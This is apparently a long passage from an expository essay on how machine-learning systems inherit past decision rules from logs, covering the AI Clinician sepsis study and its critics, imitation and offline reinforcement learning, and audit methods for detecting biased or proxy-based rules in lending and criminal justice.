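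Randomising is harder to justify when a mistake can injure someone who never agreed to the risk. Kilbertus and colleagues call full randomisation unacceptable or unethical in some settings, since it could mean releasing defendants by a coin flip. They suggest that refusing loans at random to people expected to repay would be wasteful, which is why the version above randomises only below the line. For criminal justice, they say non-deterministic decisions need a wider ethical debate. Some institutions already have usable variation in their decisions. New York, for example, assigns cases to strict and lenient judges almost at random.

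Randomising only among applicants below the approval cutoff may also be easier to defend legally. American law requires lenders to give refused applicants a notice stating the reason. A lender can give an applicant who loses this lottery the real reason for their low score, but if it refused good applicants at random, it would have to give chance as the reason. Selecting extra people from a protected group to check an old rule could face the same legal objection as adjusting defendants' records by race, even if the purpose was to find discrimination.

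In medicine, researchers can randomise when doctors do not know which of two treatments is better. They cannot do this for pneumonia patients with asthma, but doctors are uncertain about many sepsis decisions, and trials have randomly assigned patients to different blood pressure targets. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, points out that a phone app can randomise its messages frequently, but that randomising a high-risk treatment that often would be unethical. The hiring study's bonus for uncertainty and the random loan approvals at Monedo fall between these cases, because mistakes in hiring and lending waste money and time but are not usually fatal.

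### The AI Clinician

Doctors treat sepsis partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about how much of each to give. In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues tried to learn the best doses from hospital records in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They used reinforcement learning, a method for finding the sequence of decisions that leads to the highest total reward.

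The training data covered 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one Boston teaching hospital. The researchers divided up to 72 hours of each patient's records into four-hour steps and used 48 variables to sort the patients' conditions into 750 states. The two treatments had five dose levels each, which gave 25 combinations. For each combination in each state, the researchers counted how often each state came next. They assigned 100 points if the patient survived for 90 days and minus 100 if the patient died.

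The value of giving treatment *a* in state *s* is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × [*R*(*s*′) + 0.99 *V*(*s*′)]

where *T* is the probability of moving to state *s*′, *R* is any reward received there, and *V* is the value of continuing from that state. The 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. The computer picks the treatment with the highest *Q* in each state, recalculates *V* and repeats until the choices stop changing.

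Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of the policy and kept the one with the highest cautious estimate of its value. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals, where the outcome was survival to discharge. Using weighted importance sampling, they estimated the value of the AI policy at 84.5 and the doctors' policy at 56.9. The AI policy recommended vasopressors 30 percent of the time, while doctors gave them 17 percent of the time, and it recommended less fluid on average. Patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations had the lowest death rate.

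That last finding is weak evidence that the recommendations were better. Doctors often give unusually large doses to patients who are already failing, so a large gap between the actual and recommended dose may be a sign of severe illness. The 84.5 is also suspiciously high. With the 1 percent reduction per step, a survivor with a full 72 hours of records earned about 84 points, and survivors with shorter stays earned somewhat more. An average of 84.5 would therefore imply a death rate of only a few percent, but 16.4 percent of these patients died in hospital. It is hard to believe that better dosing would reduce deaths that much. More likely, most of the weight fell on a small number of survivors.

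### Critics and later tests

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), published a few months earlier, had tested four importance sampling methods on sepsis data and concluded that all such methods were unreliable for the task. In 2019, Russell Jeter and colleagues added that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors' decisions. They argued that if the method could rank no treatment above the doctors, the AI's higher score meant little.

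In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the evaluation of a no-drug policy uses only patients who received no drugs, who tend to be the healthiest. They said the AI Clinician could not have benefited in the same way, because it recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. This is a good answer to the claim that the AI scored well by avoiding treatment. But it also confirms that a policy can score well because of which patients it happens to match, and recommending more of one drug does not rule out milder forms of the same error.

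The reply also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 percent of patients in the training data had received the treatment that the AI recommended. In the other 237, the share was 5 percent or less, so one matching decision could multiply a patient's weight by 20 or more. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the system was nowhere near ready for clinical use and said it needed prospective testing. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) later assessed the system's safety against four hazards in sepsis treatment.

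Another study examined whether the system could work in emergency departments, where treatment often begins. According to the survey *Beyond Prediction* (2025), fewer than 1 percent of patients there had complete data by the sixth hour, and 49 percent received no treatment. A policy that depends on 48 intensive-care measurements would have little data to use.

In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) examined the four-hour steps that nearly all later studies had copied. They trained policies with steps of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 intensive-care stays from the same Boston database. A patient who survived earned 100 points and one who died earned none, so the doctors' score of 94.09 was roughly their patients' survival rate. The selected policies scored between 90.6 and 97.6. A policy that used four-hour steps throughout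 had an estimated score of 94.9, with a 95 percent range of 92.5 to 96.7, so it may be no better than the doctors.

The test set contained about 2,750 stays, but the effective sample sizes ranged from 2 to 431. In the data used to choose between policies, scores were close to 100 when the effective sample size was small and fell as it grew. A researcher who chose by score alone would therefore have tended to pick a policy supported by very little evidence.

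In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested a different sepsis system on the records of 6,928 patients. The system's policy had a higher estimated value than the doctors' decisions, but this advantage disappeared in patients whose possible treatments varied widely and in those with abnormal readings in several organ systems. Doctors most need advice on these patients, but the records may contain the least evidence to support it.

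The researchers then asked five sepsis experts to rate every treatment option in six complex cases. Always following the system's single recommendation would have led to an optimal choice in 31.8 percent of decisions. Physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1 percent of the time without the recommendation and 56.3 percent of the time when they saw it, often by adjusting poor advice, but this improvement was not statistically significant. Expert ratings avoid the problem of large weights, but they can still reflect mistaken habits that the experts share.

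Zhao's review found that most healthcare research of this kind still tests policies on old records. A high estimated value is a reason to test a policy on patients, first without showing staff its advice and later in a controlled trial.

### Copying the log

Imitation learning trains a model to predict an expert's decisions, as GRADE did with admissions, and uses no rewards. This is useful when the experts are good, but the method does not distinguish their skill from an old rule they followed.

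A model that copies past decisions can also predict them accurately for the wrong reason. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model trained on recordings that show the light can predict braking very well from the light alone, without learning to detect pedestrians. When the model drives, the light stays off because nobody has braked, so the model has no signal to brake. They pointed to driving simulations in which information about a car's recent past made a model better at predicting human drivers but worse at driving. They reproduced the effect in video games by showing models the player's previous action. To fix the problem, they trained a model that could work with different subsets of its inputs, then found the right subset by letting the model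 act or by asking an expert.

Later researchers called this the copycat problem and trained models to discard information about the previous action. In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) looked for a similar problem in sepsis treatment. They raised every patient's lactate reading, a sign of worsening shock, while keeping the other measurements fixed. Guidelines call for more intensive treatment in that situation, but a model that imitated doctors and could see earlier doses cut its combined dose of fluids and vasopressors by about 15 percent at moderate to high levels. A second model, which could not see earlier doses and also learned from rewards, raised the dose by about 10 percent.

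Ren and Liao think the imitator had learned from patients near death, whose doctors had stopped treatment and focused on keeping them comfortable. The records did not label these cases, so Ren and Liao could not confirm this. Komorowski and colleagues had tried to exclude patients whose doctors withdrew treatment, because decisions about them no longer aimed at survival. The two models also differed in several ways, so hiding the earlier doses may not explain the whole improvement.

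The imitator looked better by the usual measure. Its average squared error in predicting doctors' doses was 0.0098, compared with 0.0742 for the other model. Some researchers still report how closely a model matches doctors when the model is meant to improve on their decisions. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) groups its results into policy quality, safety and agreement with clinicians.

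### When staying close to the log preserves the old rule

Offline reinforcement learning trains on the rewards recorded in a fixed log, without testing any decisions itself. It can in principle make better decisions than the people who produced the log, but rare decisions can mislead it. If doctors gave an unusual dose to three patients and all three survived, the dose appears to have a 100 percent survival rate. An algorithm that searches 25 treatments for the highest estimated value will often pick a lucky result like this. An algorithm learning to play a game would try the move again and discover the mistake, but an offline algorithm can't test the dose on more patients.

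Many methods therefore keep the new policy near the old one. Batch-constrained Q-learning, which Sun and Tang used, estimates how likely doctors were to choose each treatment and then rules out those below a set probability. Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated value of treatments that the log does not support. The AI Clinician used a simpler safeguard, ignoring any transition seen fewer than five times.

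Even with this caution, an algorithm can improve on past decisions if they were inconsistent, as in Cowgill's theory of hiring. But if nearly all doctors followed the same mistaken rule, the algorithm will exclude the alternative because it appears too rarely in the data.

Suppose the lender had approved three of 100 applicants from the district and all three repaid. A method that rules out decisions with a probability below 5 percent under the lender's past policy would refuse everyone from the district. If the lender had approved 10 of the 100, the method could have compared approval with refusal. The cut-off keeps the lender from relying on three repayments that could be due to luck, but it also removes the few exceptions the lender used to make.

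Staying close to the logged decisions also doesn't correct for reasons the log doesn't record. In the earlier example of 200 patients, doctors gave the drug to exactly half, so both options would pass any reasonable threshold and the algorithm would still withhold the drug. Zhao warns that this kind of caution describes an algorithm's statistical behaviour and is not "a certificate of clinical safety". Lowering the threshold for the district would let the algorithm consider approvals there, but it would have only three loans to learn from. The lender would learn more by approving another 20 or 30 applicants at random and recording the probability of approval.

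## How an inherited rule can be detected

An investigator's choice of method depends on what they can access. A regulator may have an institution's decision log but not its model. A journalist may have a list of scores but no way to run the model on new cases. A developer who controls training can plant a known rule in the data and see which methods detect it.

### Reading the old rule from the log

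An investigator can use the log to train a readable model, such as an additive model, to predict the past decisions. Because the aim here is to copy the old policy, the model should include anything that might have influenced the officials, even variables that a lender would never put in a real scoring model, such as surname, birthplace, the loan officer's name and the date. For the lender that refused everyone from one district, a model with a district column would show approvals dropping to zero there. Without that column, the drop would appear at the North branch and look like an effect of the branch itself.

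The investigator then compares the curves with the written policy. Suppose a lender's manual requires an income of $25,000 and doesn't mention how long applicants have lived at their address. In the model, approvals rise sharply at $30,000 and fall for anyone who has moved in the past two years. Staff seem to be using a higher income threshold than the manual's and an unwritten rule against recent movers. The second pattern could also come from something missing from the file, so the investigator should ask the loan officers about it.

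Policy changes provide stronger evidence. Suppose that in January 2020 the lender bans the rule against recent movers. The approval rate for recent movers rises from 10 percent in 2019 to 50 percent in 2020, while the rate for everyone else stays at 60 percent. A general loosening of credit would probably have raised both rates, so the rule probably accounted for most of the earlier gap. If the rate for recent movers had stayed at 10 percent, staff would probably still have been applying the rule. An investigator who can run the lender's current model can score the 2020 applications with it. If the model refuses recent movers about as often as staff did in 2019, it has probably inherited the banned rule.

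### Searching for jumps

A person reading curves may miss a threshold, especially one that depends on two variables at once. *Automated Local Regression Discontinuity Design Discovery* (Herlands, McFowland and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that searches for thresholds automatically. Its purpose was to find more natural experiments for economists, who use thresholds because people just above and just below one are usually alike, so the threshold assigns them to different treatment almost at random. The method also suits an investigator looking for an old rule. It looks for jumps in the decisions, whereas the medical studies of risk curves looked for jumps in the outcomes.

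The search has five steps.

1. Fit a smooth curve that predicts the decision from the recorded facts. The curve must be too simple to follow a sudden jump, which rules out deep neural networks.
2. Take each case together with its nearest neighbours on the numeric variables.
3. Split this neighbourhood in two with a straight line through its centre, and try many angles.
4. For each split, compare two explanations. In one, the smooth curve is off by the same amount on both sides. In the other, it is off by different amounts, as it would be at a jump.
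5. Repeat the search on artificial decisions generated from the smooth curve, which contain no jump. A real result counts only if it beats the best artificial result in, say, 95 percent of these repeats.

Suppose a neighbourhood contains 200 loan applicants with incomes close to $30,000, and the smooth curve predicts that 40 percent of them will be approved. The lender approved 20 of the 100 below $30,000 and 60 of the 100 above it. These decisions are about 30 million times as likely under a jump in the approval rate from 20 to 60 percent as under a constant rate of 40 percent. Smaller ratios often arise by chance because the search tries so many splits. With 2,606 cases and neighbourhoods of 100, it makes about 258,000 comparisons, so the fifth step is needed.

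Herlands and colleagues tested the method on records with known thresholds, without giving it those thresholds. One test used 2,606 cases from a dataset of students who received extra help in mathematics if they scored below 215 on an exam. The method found the threshold at 215 and attributed it entirely to the exam score rather than to age, the other numeric variable. In the records of 44,362 students at a Canadian university, it correctly identified first-year grades as the main reason for academic probation. A version of the method not designed for yes-or-no decisions also gave considerable weight to high school grades, which were not part of the rule.

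The third test used 2.2 million visits to American emergency departments from 2002 to 2009. At the time, young people could generally stay on their parents' health insurance until 19, or until 23 if they were full-time students. The search found jumps in insurance coverage at 19 and at 23 years and three months. It also found one at 16 years and ten months, which the researchers did not explain. A standard method for detecting sudden changes found the jump at 19 but missed the one at 23.

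Herlands and colleagues discard a jump if people cluster on one side of it, because those people may have adjusted their figures to qualify. This makes sense when estimating a treatment's effect, but someone looking for an old rule should keep such jumps, since clustering suggests that applicants knew about the threshold.

The search covers only numeric variables, so it cannot find a rule about surnames or schools. It becomes less accurate with more numeric variables and can miss a rule that officials applied gradually. Later work extended the approach. *Automated Detection of Causal Inference Opportunities* looks for subgroups in which a threshold determines treatment, and Jakubowski, Somanchi and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Discovered Regression Discontinuities to Debias Conditioned-on-observable Estimators*, use the jumps to correct other estimates of a treatment's effect.

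### Comparing scores with outcomes

Sometimes an investigator has a model's scores and the real outcomes for the same people, but not the model itself. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, proposed a method for this situation. They fit one additive model to the scores and another to the outcomes, using the same people and the same variables. Since each model is a sum of curves, an analyst can subtract one from the other. For variable *i*, the difference is

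*s*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) − *o*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ)

where *s*ᵢ is the curve fitted to the scores and *o*ᵢ is the curve fitted to the outcomes. A positive difference means that the score adds more risk for that value of the variable than the outcomes support. Tan and colleagues calculate a 95 percent range for each difference so that they don't mistake noise for a finding. If the scores do not rise evenly with the outcomes, they first rescale them.

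In the earlier lending example, the curve fitted to the model's scores would have a large gap between the North branch and the others. The curve fitted to repayment would be flat, because seven in eight borrowers repaid at every branch. This difference would show that the model penalised North customers for something other than their repayment record.

Tan and colleagues recommend including race and sex in both additive models even if the original model did not use them. They argue that the race curve can show whether the scores are biased. But if the data also contain a proxy for race, the additive models can attribute the effect to the proxy instead. With both branch and district in the lender's data, the branch explains the scores completely and the district curve is flat, although the lender's model reproduces the district rule. The district curve would show the penalty only if the branch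 column were missing. An investigator should therefore also examine the curves of possible proxies, or refit the models without those proxies.

The researchers first tried the method on scores whose construction they knew. One was a formula for the risk that someone stopped by New York police had a weapon. It gave three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and one for a bulge in clothing. From 126,457 scored stops with 40 variables, the method recovered the weights of 3, 1 and 1 and gave every other variable a weight of zero. Chicago police had published 16 variables and said their score for the risk of being involved in a shooting used only eight of them. The curves fitted to the scores were flat for the other eight, which included race and sex.

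They then examined COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, using data from Broward County, Florida, obtained through the newsroom ProPublica. The two sets of curves agreed closely on the effect of previous offences. But the scores were higher for African Americans, and lower for white people, than recorded reoffending supported. They were also too high for women and too low for men. The scores implied a low risk for defendants aged 18 and 19, but that age group appeared to have the highest risk in the recorded outcomes.

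These findings are less certain than the tests on known scores. All the models, including random forests, had a typical error of about two points or more when reproducing COMPAS scores on their ten-point scale. Tan and colleagues suspected that important variables were missing and proposed a test. If the original score and the real outcome both depend on a missing variable, people whose scores are hard to reproduce will also tend to have outcomes that are hard to predict. The two sets of errors correlated at about 0.1 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores. The COMPAS correlation is weak but consistent with the poor reproduction of its scores. Some of the racial gap might therefore come from information that COMPAS had and the investigators lacked.

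If biased policing makes recorded reoffending overstate Black people's risk, comparing risk scores with those records understates the bias in the scores. If the scores and the records share the same bias, the comparison finds no difference.

Tan and colleagues also used the method to find a possible sign of outdated risk estimates at LendingClub, an online lender. For loans issued in 2007 and 2008, during the American housing crisis, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more than it did from 2009 onwards. LendingClub's risk scores changed much less between the two periods. They suggest that the company may have been slow to update its model. The comparison covers only loans that LendingClub funded.

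### Removing a variable together with its proxies

An investigator who can run the model can change its inputs and see how the predictions change. In Rotterdam, Lighthouse Reports changed one trait at a time and worked out itself which other inputs had to change too. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) automated the search for a variable's indirect influence, which is its effect on predictions through other variables.

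The audit alters the other columns just enough that none of them can predict the variable. It then runs the model on the altered data without retraining it. The more the predictions change, the more the model depended on the variable or its proxies.

In the lending example, 90 percent of applicants from the district use the North branch, compared with 10 percent of other applicants. The audit moves applicants between branches until 50 percent of each group uses the North branch.

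| | Applicants | Refused with real branches | Refused after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the district | 200 | 180 | 100 |
| From elsewhere | 800 | 80 | 400 |

The audit changes the model's decision for 40 percent of all applicants, 80 from the district and 320 from elsewhere. Scrambling only the district column would change no decisions, because the model never used that column. The 500 refusals show that much of the model's behaviour depended on information about the district. They are not a forecast of what a fair lender would do, because the altered records describe people who don't exist.

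For a numeric column, the audit changes the values but preserves each person's rank within their group. If the 30th-percentile income is $28,000 in one group and $36,000 in the other, the audit assigns $32,000 to anyone at the 30th percentile of either group. The model can still use income to distinguish richer from poorer people within each group, but income no longer reveals the group.

Adler and colleagues compared their audit of indirect influence with an existing method that measured only direct influence. They tested both on a decision tree that used census records to predict whether American adults earned more than $50,000. Under the existing method, sex and race appeared to have practically no influence. In the indirect audit, removing information about sex changed 13 percent of predictions, and removing information about race changed 8 percent. The records also listed education twice,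 as a category and as a number. The indirect audit correctly gave both versions the same influence, while the existing method did not.

Another test used data on 38,624 prisoners released in 15 American states in 1994, with models that predicted whether each would be arrested again within three years. For all three types of model, the audit ranked prior arrests, age at release and time served as the most influential variables, and sex as one of the least influential.

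The audit originally measured how much accuracy fell, but this ranked variables erratically for inaccurate models. On a German credit dataset, the order looked almost arbitrary. Adler and colleagues got steadier results by counting how many of the model's predictions changed, as in the table above. That measure is also better for finding an inherited rule, because it doesn't depend on the recorded labels being correct.

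Since the audit alters one column at a time, Adler and colleagues can't guarantee that it removes all information about an attribute such as race. Race might be predictable from two columns together even if it can't be predicted from either one alone. Showing that an attribute influences predictions also doesn't prove that the rule is unfair. If sex affects predictions through hours worked, someone still has to judge whether hours worked is a fair basis for the decision.

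*Disentangling Influence* (Marx, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) introduced a successor that works for individual people as well as whole groups. The method trains three neural networks. The first compresses each person's record into a short code. The second is trained to predict the protected characteristic from the code, and the first is trained to make this impossible. The third rebuilds the record from the code and the characteristic. An investigator can then change a person's recorded sex, use the third network to adjust everything that tends to go with it, such as occupation or marital status, and run the model being audited on the new record.

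On the census data, Marx and colleagues found substantially more influence from sex than a direct audit did, and some influence from nationality that the direct audit missed. Their method also measures its own errors. If the second network can still predict the characteristic, the audit may have missed some of its influence. This happened more often for rare values, so the results may be least reliable for small minorities. In a test on images of simple shapes, the method correctly identified the most important feature but underestimated its influence, probably because the rebuilt images were not accurate enough.

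### Testing the inputs for pockets

A bank's compliance staff may have to review hundreds of variables before anybody trains a model. They often check how strongly each variable correlates with race or sex overall. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposed looking for the value that reveals the most instead. This distributional proxy test flags a variable if, among people with some value or range of values, the share who belong to a protected group is at least

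T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

where π is the group's share of the whole population and B is the strength of evidence that the tester requires. B means how many times as common the value must be among group members as among other people. Suppose 300 of 10,000 applicants belong to a group, so π is 0.03, and the tester sets B at 19. If 19 percent of the group and 1 percent of the others have a certain value, then 57 members and 97 other people have it. Members make up 37 percent of those people, which is exactly the threshold.

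For a group that makes up half the population, the same B gives a threshold of 95 percent. Applying that threshold to every group would be much too strict for small ones. In a group that makes up 3 percent of the population, a value would have to be 614 times as common among members as among everyone else before the test flagged it.

For a categorical variable, the tester calculates the group's share at each value. For a numeric variable, the tester can first divide people into, for example, ten equal-sized bands. Narrower bands can reveal smaller concentrations of the group, but they also produce more false alarms, because the highest share among many small bands will often be high by chance. Sharma therefore recommends comparing a cautious lower estimate of the share with the threshold.

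Sharma tested the method on 10,000 artificial records in which the group made up 20 percent of the population. With B at 19, the threshold was 82.6 percent. The table shows average results for variables with a planted strength of 40, about twice what the test required.

| How the variable reveals the group | Highest group share | Correlation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The share rises steadily with the variable | 89% | 0.62 | 0.94 |
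| The share jumps in one band near the middle | 86% | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| The share is high at a value that 1% of people have | 85% | 0.18 | 0.51 |

The new test would flag all three, but the correlation and AUROC reveal only the first. In the second case, group members are concentrated in the middle, so knowing whether someone's value is high or low barely helps predict their group. In the third, 99 percent of people lack the revealing value, so it hardly affects the average. A flexible model can still isolate such values and treat the people who have them differently. On average, though, the new test missed variables of exactly the required strength. With a planted strength of 19, the highest shares were between 74 and 81 percent, just below the threshold.

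On the census data, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for being male and "wife" as a proxy for being female. It flagged birth in Jamaica or Haiti as a proxy for being Black, and birth in any of nine other places, including China, India and the Philippines, as a proxy for being Asian or Pacific Islander. A common measure of average association ranked birth in the United States above all nine, because so few of the American-born people in the data were Asian or Pacific Islander. That association is real, but it doesn't help find the small groups whose race can be inferred from their birthplace.

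A value can be flagged even when most people who have it are outside the group. The test flagged birth in the Dominican Republic as a proxy for the census category "other" race, although only about 20 percent of people born there were in that category. The category made up less than 1 percent of the data, so 20 percent was well above the threshold.

The test can also miss a proxy, as the lender's North branch shows. The branch is 9 times as common among people from the district as among others, so with B at 19, the test would not flag it. Yet the branch alone was enough for the model to refuse 180 of the district's 200 applicants. The older approach would have found it, because the correlation between branch and district is 0.73. The old school is also 9 times as common among people from the district, so it would pass too. Because the test checks one variable at a time, it would miss that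 using the North branch and having gone to that school is 81 times as common among them.

Whether a variable fails depends heavily on the choice of B. In Californian census records, people of "some other race" made up 11.7 percent of the population but, by a cautious estimate, 29 percent of those without a high school diploma. That is above the 28 percent threshold for a B of 3 but far below the 72 percent threshold for a B of 19. Sharma leaves the choice to the organisation and suggests basing it on variables that reviewers already accept. This gives a lender considerable control over which of its own variables fail. Sharma works for Upstart, an online lending marketplace that funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods.

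Lenders often have to estimate race from names and addresses, which makes values that reveal race look less revealing than they are. In one of Sharma's examples, a true share of 95 percent appears as 86 percent, so the tester has to lower the threshold. That correction fails if the variable under test was used to estimate race, as ZIP code often is.

The test shows that a variable could reveal group membership, but not that a model uses it that way. If the test flags a variable, the developer should still audit the trained model.

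### Planting a known rule

A developer who controls training can test the checks by planting a known rule in the data. For example, a lender could copy its log and change past approvals to refusals for everyone who attended one school and earned less than $40,000. It would then train a model on the altered copy and ask a colleague who doesn't know the rule to look for it using the checks. Repeating this with weaker rules would show how strong a rule must be before each check finds it. Running the checks on a model trained without a planted rule would show how often they raise false alarms.

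Herlands and colleagues similarly tested their search for jumps by randomly altering which students had received extra help, so that the records followed the 215 rule less and less closely. The search still located the threshold almost perfectly when a noticeable share of the records did not follow the rule. The results were weaker on the university records.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* reports experiments on seven datasets. The researchers flipped 20, 80 or 100 percent of the disadvantaged group's positive labels in the training data but left the test data unchanged. They then measured how much more often the model recognised true positives in the advantaged group than in the disadvantaged one. The table gives this gap in percentage points, and its second column shows how well the other variables could predict group membership.

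| Data and disadvantaged group | AUROC for predicting the group | Gap with no labels changed | Gap with 20% changed | Gap with all changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, women | 0.998 | 1 | 9 | 48 |
| Census income, women | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 55 |
| COMPAS, African Americans | 0.69 | 17 | 21 | 15 |
| Employment, people who are not white | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

The planted bias produced large gaps between the groups only where the other variables revealed who belonged to which. Without that information, a model can't apply a rule to one group alone, and the false labels also lower its predictions for similar people in the other group. The small gaps in the last two rows therefore don't mean that the bias was harmless, because in those datasets the model also recognised fewer true positives in the advantaged group.

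The researchers also removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. This made little difference in most datasets, so counting the people from each group in the log is a poor way to look for an inherited rule.

The researchers next tried to detect the planted bias using only the biased data, since a real institution rarely has clean data for comparison. For label bias, they measured how well a model could separate positive from negative cases in each group. False labels should make this harder for the disadvantaged group, and in almost every dataset the difference between the groups grew as the researchers changed more labels. On COMPAS the change was barely noticeable. Other measures tracked the strength of proxies and the size of each group. None of these measures has a threshold for how much bias is too much, so they are mainly useful for comparing datasets.

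This check may miss the kind of rule that institutions follow. The researchers randomly chose which labels to change, which made those labels hard to predict, whereas a strict old rule produces predictable labels. If an employer rejected every woman with a career break, a model that knows about career breaks could predict those rejections perfectly, and the labels for women would look as orderly as those for men. A better test would plant rules that depend on recorded facts, as in the example of the school and the $40,000 income.

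### When two histories leave the same log

Some of these methods can make up for each other's gaps.

| Method | What the investigator needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Readable model of past decisions | The log | Reasons that officials never recorded |
| Search for jumps | The log, with numeric variables | Gradual rules, and rules about names or places |
| Distill-and-compare | Scores, outcomes and facts about the same people | Bias that the scores and outcomes share |
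| Indirect-influence audit | The ability to run the model, and data on the protected characteristic | Proxies that work only in combination |
| Distributional proxy test | The inputs and each person's group | Combinations of variables, and whether the model uses them |
| Planted rule | Control of training | Old rules unlike the planted ones |

None of the methods can always tell an unjust rule from a real difference in risk. Suppose 200 people from one area apply to a lender. On paper they look just like its other applicants, 90 percent of whom repay when they get a loan. The lender approves only 20 of the 200, and 18 of those 20 repay. Either an unjust rule or a real difference in risk could have produced this record.

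| | Unjust rule | Real difference in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Approved applicants from the area | 20 | 20 |
| Approved applicants who repaid | 18 | 18 |
| Refused applicants from the area | 180 | 180 |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 162 | 90 |

In the case of the unjust rule, the loan officers disliked the area and approved a few people more or less arbitrarily. In the case of the real difference, a local employer was about to close, so the officers phoned each applicant to find out who worked there and approved 20 people whose jobs were safe. They did not write down what they had learned.

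The two histories differ only in the last row of the table, which the log does not contain. In both, a readable model will show that the lender rarely approved people from the area, and distill-and-compare will show that a score trained on the approvals penalises the area more than repayment seems to justify. That second finding is correct if the rule was unjust, but it is a false alarm if the difference was real, because the 20 borrowers were then safer than their neighbours. More records of the same kind would not show which history is true. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* also says of its own measures that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data about groups that really differ.

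If notes of the phone calls survive, an analyst can check whether the officers asked about the employer and whether the answers explain who got a loan. If applicants went to strict and lenient officers at random, an analyst could compare the officers' results, as researchers did with New York's judges. Records from other lenders could also help, although those lenders may have picked their borrowers just as carefully.

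The most direct test is to approve a random sample of the 180 refused applicants. Of ten approved, about nine would repay if the rule was unjust and about five if the risk was real. A lender that judged the rule unjust whenever at least eight repaid would be wrong about 7 percent of the time if the rule was unjust and 5 percent if the risk was real. With 40 loans and a threshold of 29 repayments, the chance of a mistake would be less than one in 300 in either case. At the earlier figures of $300 earned on a repaid loan and $700 lost on a default, the 40 loans would on average earn the lender $8,000 if the rule was unjust and cost it $8,000 if the risk was real.
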